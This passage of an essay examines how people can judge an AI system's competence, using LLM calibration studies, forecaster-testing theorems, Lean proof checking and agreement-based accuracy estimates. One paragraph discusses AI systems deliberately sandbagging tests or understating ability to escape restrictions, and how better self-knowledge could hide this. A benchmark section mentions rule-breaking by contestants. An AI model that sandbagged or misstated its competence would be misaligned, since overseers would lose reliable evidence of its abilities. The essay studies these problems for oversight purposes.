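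The gap was large on ordinary programming work too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and had another copy of each model estimate the probability that the finished work was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the paper's methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

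Seeing the finished work didn't seem to help. Estimates made before any attempt separated successes from failures slightly better, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.30. But it lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and rescaling the original estimates to fit the results reduced the error to 0.01. An overseer with a record of outcomes can therefore correct for overconfidence, but rescaling can't separate two cases to which the model gives the same estimate.

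Newer models show smaller gaps on some tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success on two sets of command-line tasks by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

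Overconfidence also affects which work a model takes on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too much work. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half and its profits rose, though it hadn't become any better at telling which contracts it could complete.

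Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate if somebody knows the outcomes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model by rewarding it for stating a confidence close to the result of each attempt. In simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The method requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded, which is easy in a simulation but hard in cases such as a tumour that may never grow.

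Even a system that recognises when a person is better placed to act may not hand over the whole decision. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired language models with human partners in a maze. On each turn, the model either moved its own piece or gave the move to the human. When the human's piece was closer to the target, three strong models gave the human the first move about 80% of the time. They always told the human which way to go, although they could have left the choice open. This was sensible in the maze, because the models had the full map and the humans, who were four of the researchers, saw only the area around their piece. It would be less welcome in a hospital, because a radiologist who receives a difficult scan with the system's tentative diagnosis attached is no longer giving an independent reading.

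### What a self-claim is worth

A self-claim is an AI system's own report of what it can do or how likely it is to be right. Suppose the hospital's committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is competent at abdominal CT, and then the system claims that it is. How far the committee should change its mind depends on how often competent and incompetent systems would make the same claim. If a competent system would make it 95% of the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

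(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The claim has raised the committee's confidence from 50% to about 51%. If an incompetent system would make the claim only 20% of the time, the committee's confidence would rise to about 83% instead. The competent system behaves the same way in both examples, so the difference comes entirely from how often an incompetent system would make the claim. The committee can't learn that from the claim itself, however confident it sounds. The two models that both predicted 88% on the same command-line task illustrate the problem.

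An admission of incompetence can be more informative than a claim of competence. In the first example, a competent system would deny its competence 5% of the time and an incompetent one 10% of the time, so a denial would lower the committee's confidence from 50% to 33%. In the second example, a denial would lower it to about 6%. The committee should therefore take a denial seriously even from a system that claims competence so often that its claims are almost uninformative.

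The mathematics study provides real figures, if we count an estimate of 75% or more as a claim to be able to solve a problem. The model made this claim for four of the nine problems it solved and 13 of the 78 it didn't. A claim was about 2.7 times as likely when the model solved the problem, which would raise a 50% prior chance of success to about 73%. But the model solved only about a tenth of the problems, so a claim raises the chance of success to only about 24%. These figures are rough because the model solved only nine problems. Khaitan and colleagues reasonably suggest using such estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict which ones the model will solve.

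The committee needs figures of this kind for abdominal CT, and it can get them only from a record of earlier claims and their results. It can learn very little about how the system performs in radiology from figures on mathematics or programming. Even a relevant record may be misleading if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if a claimant with no knowledge could pass the test.

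People also tend to update their beliefs about AI too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. As participants saw it succeed or fail, they changed their estimates of its accuracy at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs between tasks, so someone who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next about three or four points higher. Committee members impressed by the system's X-ray readings might therefore expect too much of it on CT and take too long to change their minds.

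### How people respond when an AI abstains

An AI that sometimes declines to answer may look as if it knows its limits. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's willingness to take its advice. In the study, 455 participants made eight financial decisions. Some had an AI that advised every time. Others were told that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but it gave no advice on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random.

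On the last two decisions, everyone received sound advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% of those with the abstaining AI switched to its recommendation, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% with the abstaining AI and 73.4% with the AI that always advised, a difference that could have been chance. The researchers think the self-rated experts followed more of the abstaining AI's advice because they had found it less tiring to deal with.

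The AI's silences were random, so nobody could have used them to tell when it was reliable. They did no harm here because all its advice was good. With a worse adviser, the same silences could have led confident people to accept more bad advice. A hospital should therefore check whether a system abstains on the scans it would have misread before treating its abstentions as a sign of good judgement.

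Users can also get around an abstention. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for policy and development research, built to say "I don't know" when it lacked evidence. Some users valued this, but one complained that too many of these answers would send people to Google. Another kept rewording questions until AVA gave an answer. A doctor might do the same, resubmitting a scan with a slightly different clinical note until the system stopped deferring. If small changes in wording can greatly change how well a system performs, an answer obtained by rewording deserves less trust than one the system gave on the first try.

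### Why a system might overstate or understate its ability

An AI system can overstate its competence without having a motive to. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that only one of ten influential evaluations gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones. An agent may also be inclined to justify a course of action it has already started, which is how *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) explains the inflated confidence it measured.

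Models can also understate their abilities without any intent to deceive. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when they had that option. Without it, they answered about 66% of the same questions correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always said that the question had no answer. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Their knowledge of how long things take comes from training data, not from experience of their own speed.

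A system may also misstate its competence because it or its developer has a stake in the answer. Claiming too much would benefit a system that had come to pursue wider scope, or a developer that profits from it. Claiming too little could help a system avoid blame for errors or escape restrictions that people impose on capable systems. Researchers call it sandbagging when a system deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. Barkan and colleagues point out that sandbagging takes self-knowledge, because a system can't hit a chosen score without knowing which questions it would otherwise get right. Today's models are overconfident, so they would probably score far enough below their target for testers to notice. Better self-knowledge would make a system's deferrals more useful to an honest hospital, but it would also remove this way of catching sandbagging.

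## Testing a forecaster who may know more than the tester

The hospital's committee could keep a track record of the system's forecasts instead of asking the system how good it is. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence. But the committee still has to decide which records count as a pass, and many sensible-looking rules pass forecasters who know nothing. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the study of this problem "strategic hypothesis testing".

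Economists usually model this problem with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob claims to know the process that generates a series of events, such as whether it rains each day. Knowing the process means knowing the right probability of rain each day, given the weather so far, but not whether it will rain. Alice doesn't know the process and wants to find out whether Bob does. She tells him in advance which combinations of forecasts and weather will pass. Each day he announces a probability, and then they both see the weather. Bob may be informed and honest, or he may be a bluffer who knows only Alice's rule.

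Alice wants an informed Bob to pass almost always, whatever the true process is, and a bluffer to run a real risk of failing. A manipulable test doesn't create that risk, because someone with no knowledge can be nearly sure of passing it.

### Passing without knowing anything

Suppose the test lasts one day, and Alice fails Bob only if something he called less than 5% likely happens. If Bob knows the true probability of rain, he will fail less than 5% of the time. But he can also be certain to pass without knowing anything about the weather, by announcing a 50% chance of rain.

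Alice can't fix this by penalising vague forecasts. On some days the true chance of rain is 50%, and an honest expert will say so. If she failed that forecast whenever it rained, or whenever it stayed dry, she would fail the expert half the time. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that a one-day test that reliably passes informed forecasters can hardly avoid passing everyone.

A longer test doesn't solve the problem. Alice could compare Bob's average forecast over 100 days with the share of days on which it rained, but Bob can pass this test without being able to predict rain. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes how. Bob keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days. He forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. The total never gets more than half a day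 from zero, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency.

After the first day, the recipe amounts to predicting with complete confidence that each day will be like the one before. A diagnostic system that gave every patient the previous patient's diagnosis would pass the same test.

### Calibration

A calibration test is harder to pass. Alice takes the days when Bob announced a 30% chance of rain and checks that it rained on about 30% of them, then does the same for every other probability he announced. The copying recipe would usually fail, because it doesn't always rain on the day after a rainy day.

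Good calibration can still go with very little knowledge. Foster and Vohra give an example in which dry and rainy days alternate:

| | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Second forecaster | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | No |

The third forecaster is much more useful than the first, but only the first would pass.

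Always saying 50% works here because it rains on half the days. A bluffer who doesn't know how often it rains needs something more flexible, and no fixed rule is safe. If it rained exactly when his rule gave a forecast below 50%, he would be badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that he can avoid this by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Each day he can use past forecasts and weather to set the odds of choosing each possible forecast, in a way that makes him almost certain to be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of weather.

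Alice could add finer checks, such as calibration on even-numbered days or on days after rain. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later showed that a bluffer can eventually satisfy every check on a list, even if the list includes every check a computer program could carry out.

Randomising can also defeat tests that have nothing to do with calibration. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which Alice compares Bob with a benchmark forecaster. Say the test lasts ten days and the benchmark treats each day as a fair coin toss, so that each of the 1,024 possible sequences has the same probability. Bob passes if the actual sequence was more likely under his forecasts than under the benchmark's. If he is bluffing, he can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He then fails only if the sequence he picked comes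 up, a 1 in 1,024 chance. An honest Bob who knew the weather really was like a coin toss would always fail, because his forecasts would be the same as the benchmark's.

### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a cleverer test would not help Alice if it ends after a fixed time and reliably passes an informed Bob whatever the true process is. For every such test, a bluffer has a forecasting method that will probably pass on any sequence of outcomes.

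*A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) extends the result to cases in which Alice knows that the process belongs to some set and accepts only forecasts that fit a process in that set. The set has to be convex, which means that if two processes are possible, so is a process that starts with a coin toss to decide which of them will run. It also has to be compact, which roughly means that if possible processes get closer and closer to some limit, the limit is possible too. If the test passes an informed Bob with probability at least 1 − *ε*, a bluffer can pass with probability greater than 1 − *ε* − *δ*, where *δ* is as small as he likes.

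The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the process, Bob chooses his forecasts, and he wins if he passes. Suppose first that Nature has to choose before Bob and that he sees the choice. He can then pass with probability at least 1 − *ε* by announcing the true process, because Alice designed her test to pass people who do that.

The minimax theorem now lets Bob go first. It applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players may randomise. Under certain conditions, which convexity and compactness help to meet, a player who commits to a random strategy in advance can guarantee almost as much as one who responds to the opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if you knew the odds with which your opponent chose each move, you could always at least break even on average. You can guarantee the same without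 knowing those odds by playing each move a third of the time.

Let *F*(*ζ*, *μ*) be Bob's chance of passing when he draws his forecasts from a random mix *ζ* and the process *μ* generates the data. Then

sup*ζ* min*μ* *F*(*ζ*, *μ*) = min*μ* sup*ζ* *F*(*ζ*, *μ*) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

Bob chooses his mix knowing the process on the right of the equals sign, as an expert would, and without knowing it on the left, as a bluffer would. Choosing a process at random doesn't help Nature, because in a convex set a random choice between processes is itself one of the processes, and an informed Bob could have announced it.

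More data alone doesn't help. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) showed that if Alice puts no restriction on the process and uses only day-by-day forecasts, a bluffer can pass practically any test that an informed forecaster reliably passes, even a test that runs forever.

Alice may therefore learn very little from a pass on such a test, just as the committee learns little from a system's claim to be competent if an incompetent system would be almost as likely to make it. But a bluffer has to know the test, or at least how likely Alice is to choose each test she is considering. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass every good test, so Alice gains something if Bob can't predict which one she will use.

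The proof also establishes only that a winning strategy exists, and finding it may be hard. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, designed by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that a bluffer could be sure of passing only if he could factor large numbers, which is hard enough that much commercial encryption has relied on it. They suggest being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test vastly simpler than itself. AI systems are often vastly more complicated than the tests people give them.

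### Restricting the possible processes

Alice can do better if she knows enough about the process. Suppose Bob claims to know the bias of a coin, and both know that the bias is fixed and the tosses are independent. He has to name the bias before she tosses the coin 100 times.

Alice can use a benchmark forecaster who considers every bias equally likely and therefore gives each number of heads, from 0 to 100, a probability of 1/101. Bob passes if the bias he named gives the observed number of heads a higher probability than that. If he says 50%, he passes with anything from 40 to 60 heads, which a fair coin produces about 96% of the time. If he is bluffing, his chance of passing, averaged over all biases, is at most about 21%, because no bias he could name passes on more than 21 of the 101 possible results. For some coins, then, his chance must be that low or lower.

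This works because the set isn't convex. If a toss decides which of two differently biased coins to use, the resulting process isn't the same as flipping a coin with one known bias. Pomatto proves that Alice can test a set of processes exactly when some weighted average of their forecasts is very different from every process in the set. She can then use that average as her benchmark. He also proves that benchmark tests of this general form are the hardest to manipulate for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing an expert. The set of Markov processes, in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's outcome, meets the condition.

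The coin can become untestable again if Bob is allowed to say that he is unsure of the bias and give odds for each possibility. The allowed processes are then the exchangeable ones, in which the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, and that set is convex and compact. Bob can now say that every bias is equally likely. Somebody may have chosen the coin that way, so Alice has to pass him. Sandroni and Shmaya show that there is a test for this set that a bluffer can't be sure of passing, but it needs unlimited data. With any finite number of tosses, a bluffer can pass Alice's test, however accurately she estimates the bias.

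Restricting the process may also leave Alice with little need for Bob. Olszewski and Sandroni note that if she knew the process was as simple as independent tosses of one coin, she could work out the bias from the data without him. Pomatto shows that she can't test a set made up of some reference process and others sufficiently close to it. So if Alice already has a good model of patient deaths, she can't use a test of this kind to find out whether Bob's small corrections to it reflect real knowledge.

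### Forecasts for histories that never happen

In all the tests so far, Bob commits only to forecasts for the history that actually occurs. Alice could instead make him give her a complete theory at the start, with a probability for each day after every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that this can make a test non-manipulable, although their proof relied on a disputed assumption about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni then constructed a test that doesn't need that assumption in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009).

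Roughly, Alice draws up an infinite list of sequences that comes as close as she likes to any sequence that could occur. Around each one she marks a zone of sequences that begin in the same way. She makes the zones so small that, according to Bob's theory, the data will almost certainly miss all of them. Bob fails if the data land in any zone, so if he is informed, he will almost certainly pass. A bluffer can't be sure of passing, even if he chooses his theory at random, because every theory he might choose has zones around the same listed sequences, and some data would land in the zones of nearly all those theories at once.

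Alice needs Bob's complete theory because how small the zones should be depends on his forecasts for histories that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a bluffer is likely to fail the test, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. Foster and Vohra add that a bluffer can take an extremely long time to fail tests of this type. A hospital could not use a test that might take that long.

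### Comparing rival experts

Alice might do better with two experts. If one forecasts a 40% chance of rain on the same days that the other forecasts 30%, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both forecasts. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses this idea to build a test that checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. An informed expert passes whatever the others do. If an informed expert is present, a bluffer fails under most possible processes, but "most" is meant in a technical sense that doesn't give the probability that he fails.

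Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found a simpler comparison that works when Alice knows that one of two experts is informed. She multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and picks the expert with the higher product. If one expert gave 70% to what happened on each of ten days and the other gave 50%, the first expert's product would be about 29 times as high. After a fixed number of days, a bluffer is unlikely to win unless his forecasts have nearly always been close to the truth.

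Alice may be comparing two bluffers, and her comparison will still pick a winner, who may know nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in other work that bluffers can independently pass any test meant to pick out whoever knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that two bluffers can almost never pass together, but it also fails some experts. It also assumes that the bluffers can't coordinate their random choices. If they can, they may act as a single forecaster and both pass.

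A bluffer has a further advantage if he knows exactly how his rival makes forecasts. Foster and Vohra explain that the rival's forecasts and Alice's method of comparison then form a test he knows in advance, so Sandroni's theorem applies again.

### Contracts that only the informed accept

Alice could also try to deter bluffers by offering a contract that only an informed forecaster would accept. Suppose she pays Bob $100 for his forecasts but charges him $1,000 if he fails the test. If Bob is informed and fails 5% of the time, he expects to make $50. If the test is manipulable, a bluffer can expect about the same. If it isn't, there is some process under which a bluffer would almost certainly fail and lose about $900. In Olszewski and Sandroni's analysis, he then refuses the contract because they assume he judges it by the worst case, but a more optimistic bluffer might accept it.

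Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, combine payment with competition. They use the Brier score, which rewards forecasts for being close to what happens and is highest on average for someone who announces the true probabilities. Each expert receives the difference between his score and his rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert therefore expects to earn at least the bonus, while a pessimistic bluffer expects to lose money because his rival might be informed. Their claim that this concludes the debate seems too strong, because Alice has to tailor the bonus to what the bluffer considers possible, and two bluffers who agree to submit identical forecasts will each collect it without risk.

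*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) expands the definition of an expert to include the ability to investigate. If experts can't find out more than they already know, any contract that all of them would accept is also acceptable to every charlatan. But experts often know how to investigate, and Alice can use a contract that relies on this ability. She pays Bob a fee, he names the outcome he considers least likely, and he pays a penalty if it happens.

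One of their examples has two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. A pilot study would point to the right theory 75% of the time. With a fee of $45, a penalty of $100 and a study that costs $2, Bob's prospects depend on whether he can do the study:

- A charlatan who is evenly split between the theories faces a 50% chance of the penalty and expects to lose $5.
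- An expert with the same beliefs can do the study first. This cuts the chance of the penalty to 37.5%, and he expects to make $5.50.
- A charlatan who is sure of one theory thinks that the chance of the penalty is only 25%. He expects to make $20 and signs.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this last problem is unavoidable, because no contract that every expert would accept can deter all charlatans regardless of their beliefs. Such contracts deter people who know they are ignorant but not people who are confidently wrong, as the language models that accepted too many programming contracts were.

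### What carries over to AI systems

These theorems apply to an AI system if it forecasts probabilities, the tester doesn't know the true process, and something adapts the forecasts to the test, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A developer who trains the system until it passes a published calibration test is adapting it, and might produce forecasts that pass without much knowledge behind them. The committee should therefore give little weight to a certificate of good calibration alone. In a smaller-scale example, Kaddour and colleagues rescaled models' confidence, which almost eliminated calibration error but didn't help to tell good work from bad.

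The bluffing strategies rely on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. The committee can prevent this by giving the system 500 old cases at once and withholding the results. A system that knew how common each disease was could still be well calibrated by quoting that figure for every patient, but the repeated figure would be easy to notice.

Some of the solutions are more practical with software than with people. No human expert could write down a forecast for every possible history, but a frozen copy of a program serves as such a list, because the committee can run it on any history, including ones that never happen. This does not shorten the long wait, however. Comparing rivals may be less reliable with AI, because two systems built on the same data may make the same mistakes, and two copies of one system can produce identical forecasts. Contracts would have to bind the vendor,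 who has money to lose and can pay for a pilot study on the hospital's own patients.

The theorems don't cover exams whose answers the tester already knows. Suppose the committee collects 100 abdominal scans, half from patients in whom surgeons found a tumour and half from patients whom doctors have since confirmed to be tumour-free. It asks the system for a yes or no on each and sets the pass mark at 80. Someone who guessed would have less than one chance in a billion of passing. This doesn't contradict Sandroni, because his theorem applies to tests that pass anyone who announces the true probabilities. An expert who correctly said that every scan was a toss-up would fail this exam. The committee can accept that, because it has no use for a system that can say only "50%", even when that is correct.

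On Raz's account, the committee needs to know whether doctors would do better by following the system than by relying on their own judgement, not whether the system has found the true process. Olszewski and Pęski (2011) observe in *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts* that research on testing experts doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. Foster and Vohra say that scoring rules such as the Brier score are good for comparing forecasters, here the system and the doctors. Scoring rules aren't suitable for certifying a single forecaster, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, which Alice doesn't know.

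One common version of the Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one patient in five has a disease and the cases are unrelated. On average, the system that copies the previous patient's diagnosis would score 0.32, while saying 50% every time would score 0.25 and saying 20% every time would score 0.16. The copying system passed Alice's test of averages, but it scores worse here than a forecaster who knows only how common the disease is. If the hospital's system beat its radiologists by this measure on a large, representative set of CT cases, the committee would have good evidence for following it on similar cases, even if nobody could say whether its probabilities were correct.

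## Checking results without the skill to produce them

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If a computer suggests 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can check the answer in a minute, without knowing how it found those numbers or how often the computer is right. This is a counterexample to the third premise of the regress, that nobody can assess a judgement without being at least as competent as whoever made it.

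How common such cases are is a major open question in computer science. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes the P versus NP problem as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. A hospital can check results without that proof, as long as its own staff find the tasks easier to check than to do.

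Often only one kind of answer is easy to check. If the hospital's system reports a tumour in the left kidney, a surgeon knows where to take a sample, and a committee member can read the laboratory's report. If the system reports a clear scan, the surgeon has no particular place to look, and checking takes about as much skill as reading the scan from scratch.

Someone who checks a computer's answer by multiplying 83 by 97 themselves isn't deferring to the computer. People need competence-based authority for the results they don't check, and checking some results can help to justify relying on the rest. Suppose a hospital establishes the truth about 300 randomly chosen scans and finds that its AI system made no serious errors on them. If the system made serious errors on 1% of scans, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. The true rate is therefore probably below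 1%, at least for scans like those.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem as an exact statement, followed by a proof in code. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The software that finds the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

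Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers whether it is circular for one computer to check another's work. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, applies logical rules literally, whereas an AI model works statistically, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 consisted of about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared its "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

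People who rely on the kernel must also trust the axioms a proof starts from. A Lean author can skip a step by writing "sorry", which Lean flags, or can add new axioms. Mintpath describes its public code repository *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, a problem that is still open. The proof contains no "sorry", but it adds two axioms that Mintpath says are classical results with published proofs. The kernel can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as Mintpath wrote them, and a single false axiom can make any statement provable.

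A person must also confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0 there, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Someone who forgets this can state a different theorem from the one they had in mind, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

Reading a theorem's statement doesn't get harder as the proof gets longer. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. A schoolchild can understand the statement, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

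### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The problem concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 grid, either calculation has more than six billion terms when written out in full. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparably fast ones.

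VP is the class of such calculations in which the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. The proofs show that the permanent isn't in VP.

Anthropic's proof takes up about 70 pages as a paper and 73,000 lines in Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Three independently written checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that no human mathematician had checked it. So the reasons to believe the theorem didn't depend on anyone having followed the argument, let alone being able to come up with it. OpenAI's proof, which takes a different approach, appeared about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років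 пошуків*.

Somebody still has to read the definitions, which takes some knowledge of mathematics. In some number systems, 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. The reader has to check that the formal statement about the permanent excludes those systems. A good graduate student could probably do that, although the best researchers in the field had failed to find a proof in 47 years.

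The checkers establish that this theorem is true, but they don't show that the model is usually right about mathematics. The model that Khaitan and colleagues studied settled only nine of the 87 conjectures it had picked as promising. These failures do little harm when the checker is reliable, because nobody has to believe an attempt it rejects. But the hospital can't use Lean on scans, because nobody can write down axioms that imply a shadow is a tumour.

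### Scoring the outcome

Where proof isn't possible, people can sometimes measure how well the work turned out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for experiment design in AI research. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The contestant, a human or an AI model, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent writes the code, so that the contest doesn't measure programming skill. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, and a program scores the final result on data the contestant has never seen.

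Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing the experts and models needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It attempted seven of the eight tasks and refused the other. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

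Someone who has never designed an experiment can understand this comparison, but setting it up took skill. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each task, and before the contest began, they and AI systems looked for ways to cheat. Afterwards an AI auditor built on Opus 5.5, one of the contestants, searched every attempt for rule-breaking, and people confirmed whatever it flagged. The most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress.

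An AI system can also score well despite poor judgement along the way. Claude Fable 5.1 was an estimated 1.7 times or so as efficient as the experts, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no advantage. Yet it rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance. The strongest human contestants measured that variation at the start and ignored any improvement smaller than it. A hospital that wanted to know whether a single result was real might still do better to ask one of them.

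### Contradictions

People can also catch errors without knowing the right answer. If the system describes a normal gallbladder in a patient who had theirs removed in 2019, a clerk with the patient's file can see that something is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the same idea to assess classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. If two categories can't overlap and the classifiers put an item in both, at least one classifier has made a mistake.

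Disagreements among judges can reveal a limit on how accurate they are as a group. Suppose two systems give yes-or-no readings of the same 100 scans and disagree on 30. Exactly one system is wrong on each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 errors, and at least one system has made 15 or more. If a hospital requires 90% accuracy on these scans, it knows that at least one system has not met the requirement.

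In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) develops alarms based on this kind of reasoning. The alarms have no false positives if the questions have right answers, but they can't identify which judge is at fault or detect a mistake that all the judges share. If the two systems had agreed on all 100 scans, they could both have been right every time or wrong every time.

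### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows how the agreement among three judges can reveal how accurate each one is, given a strong assumption. Suppose three systems answer yes or no about a large number of scans, and nobody knows the right answers. The first and second systems agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%.

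Two judges agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and they are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, their rate of agreement is

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

It helps to rewrite this in terms of each judge's edge over guessing, *x* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation becomes

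2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂.

The three agreement rates therefore give *x*₁*x*₂ = 0.48, *x*₁*x*₃ = 0.32 and *x*₂*x*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves *x*₁² = 0.64, so *x*₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. In one formula,

*p*₁ = ½ + ½√[(2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)].

The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

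Judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as judges who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the committee has to rule out the lower accuracies. Here it only needs to know that one of the three judges beats chance, because the agreement rates then imply that the other two do too.

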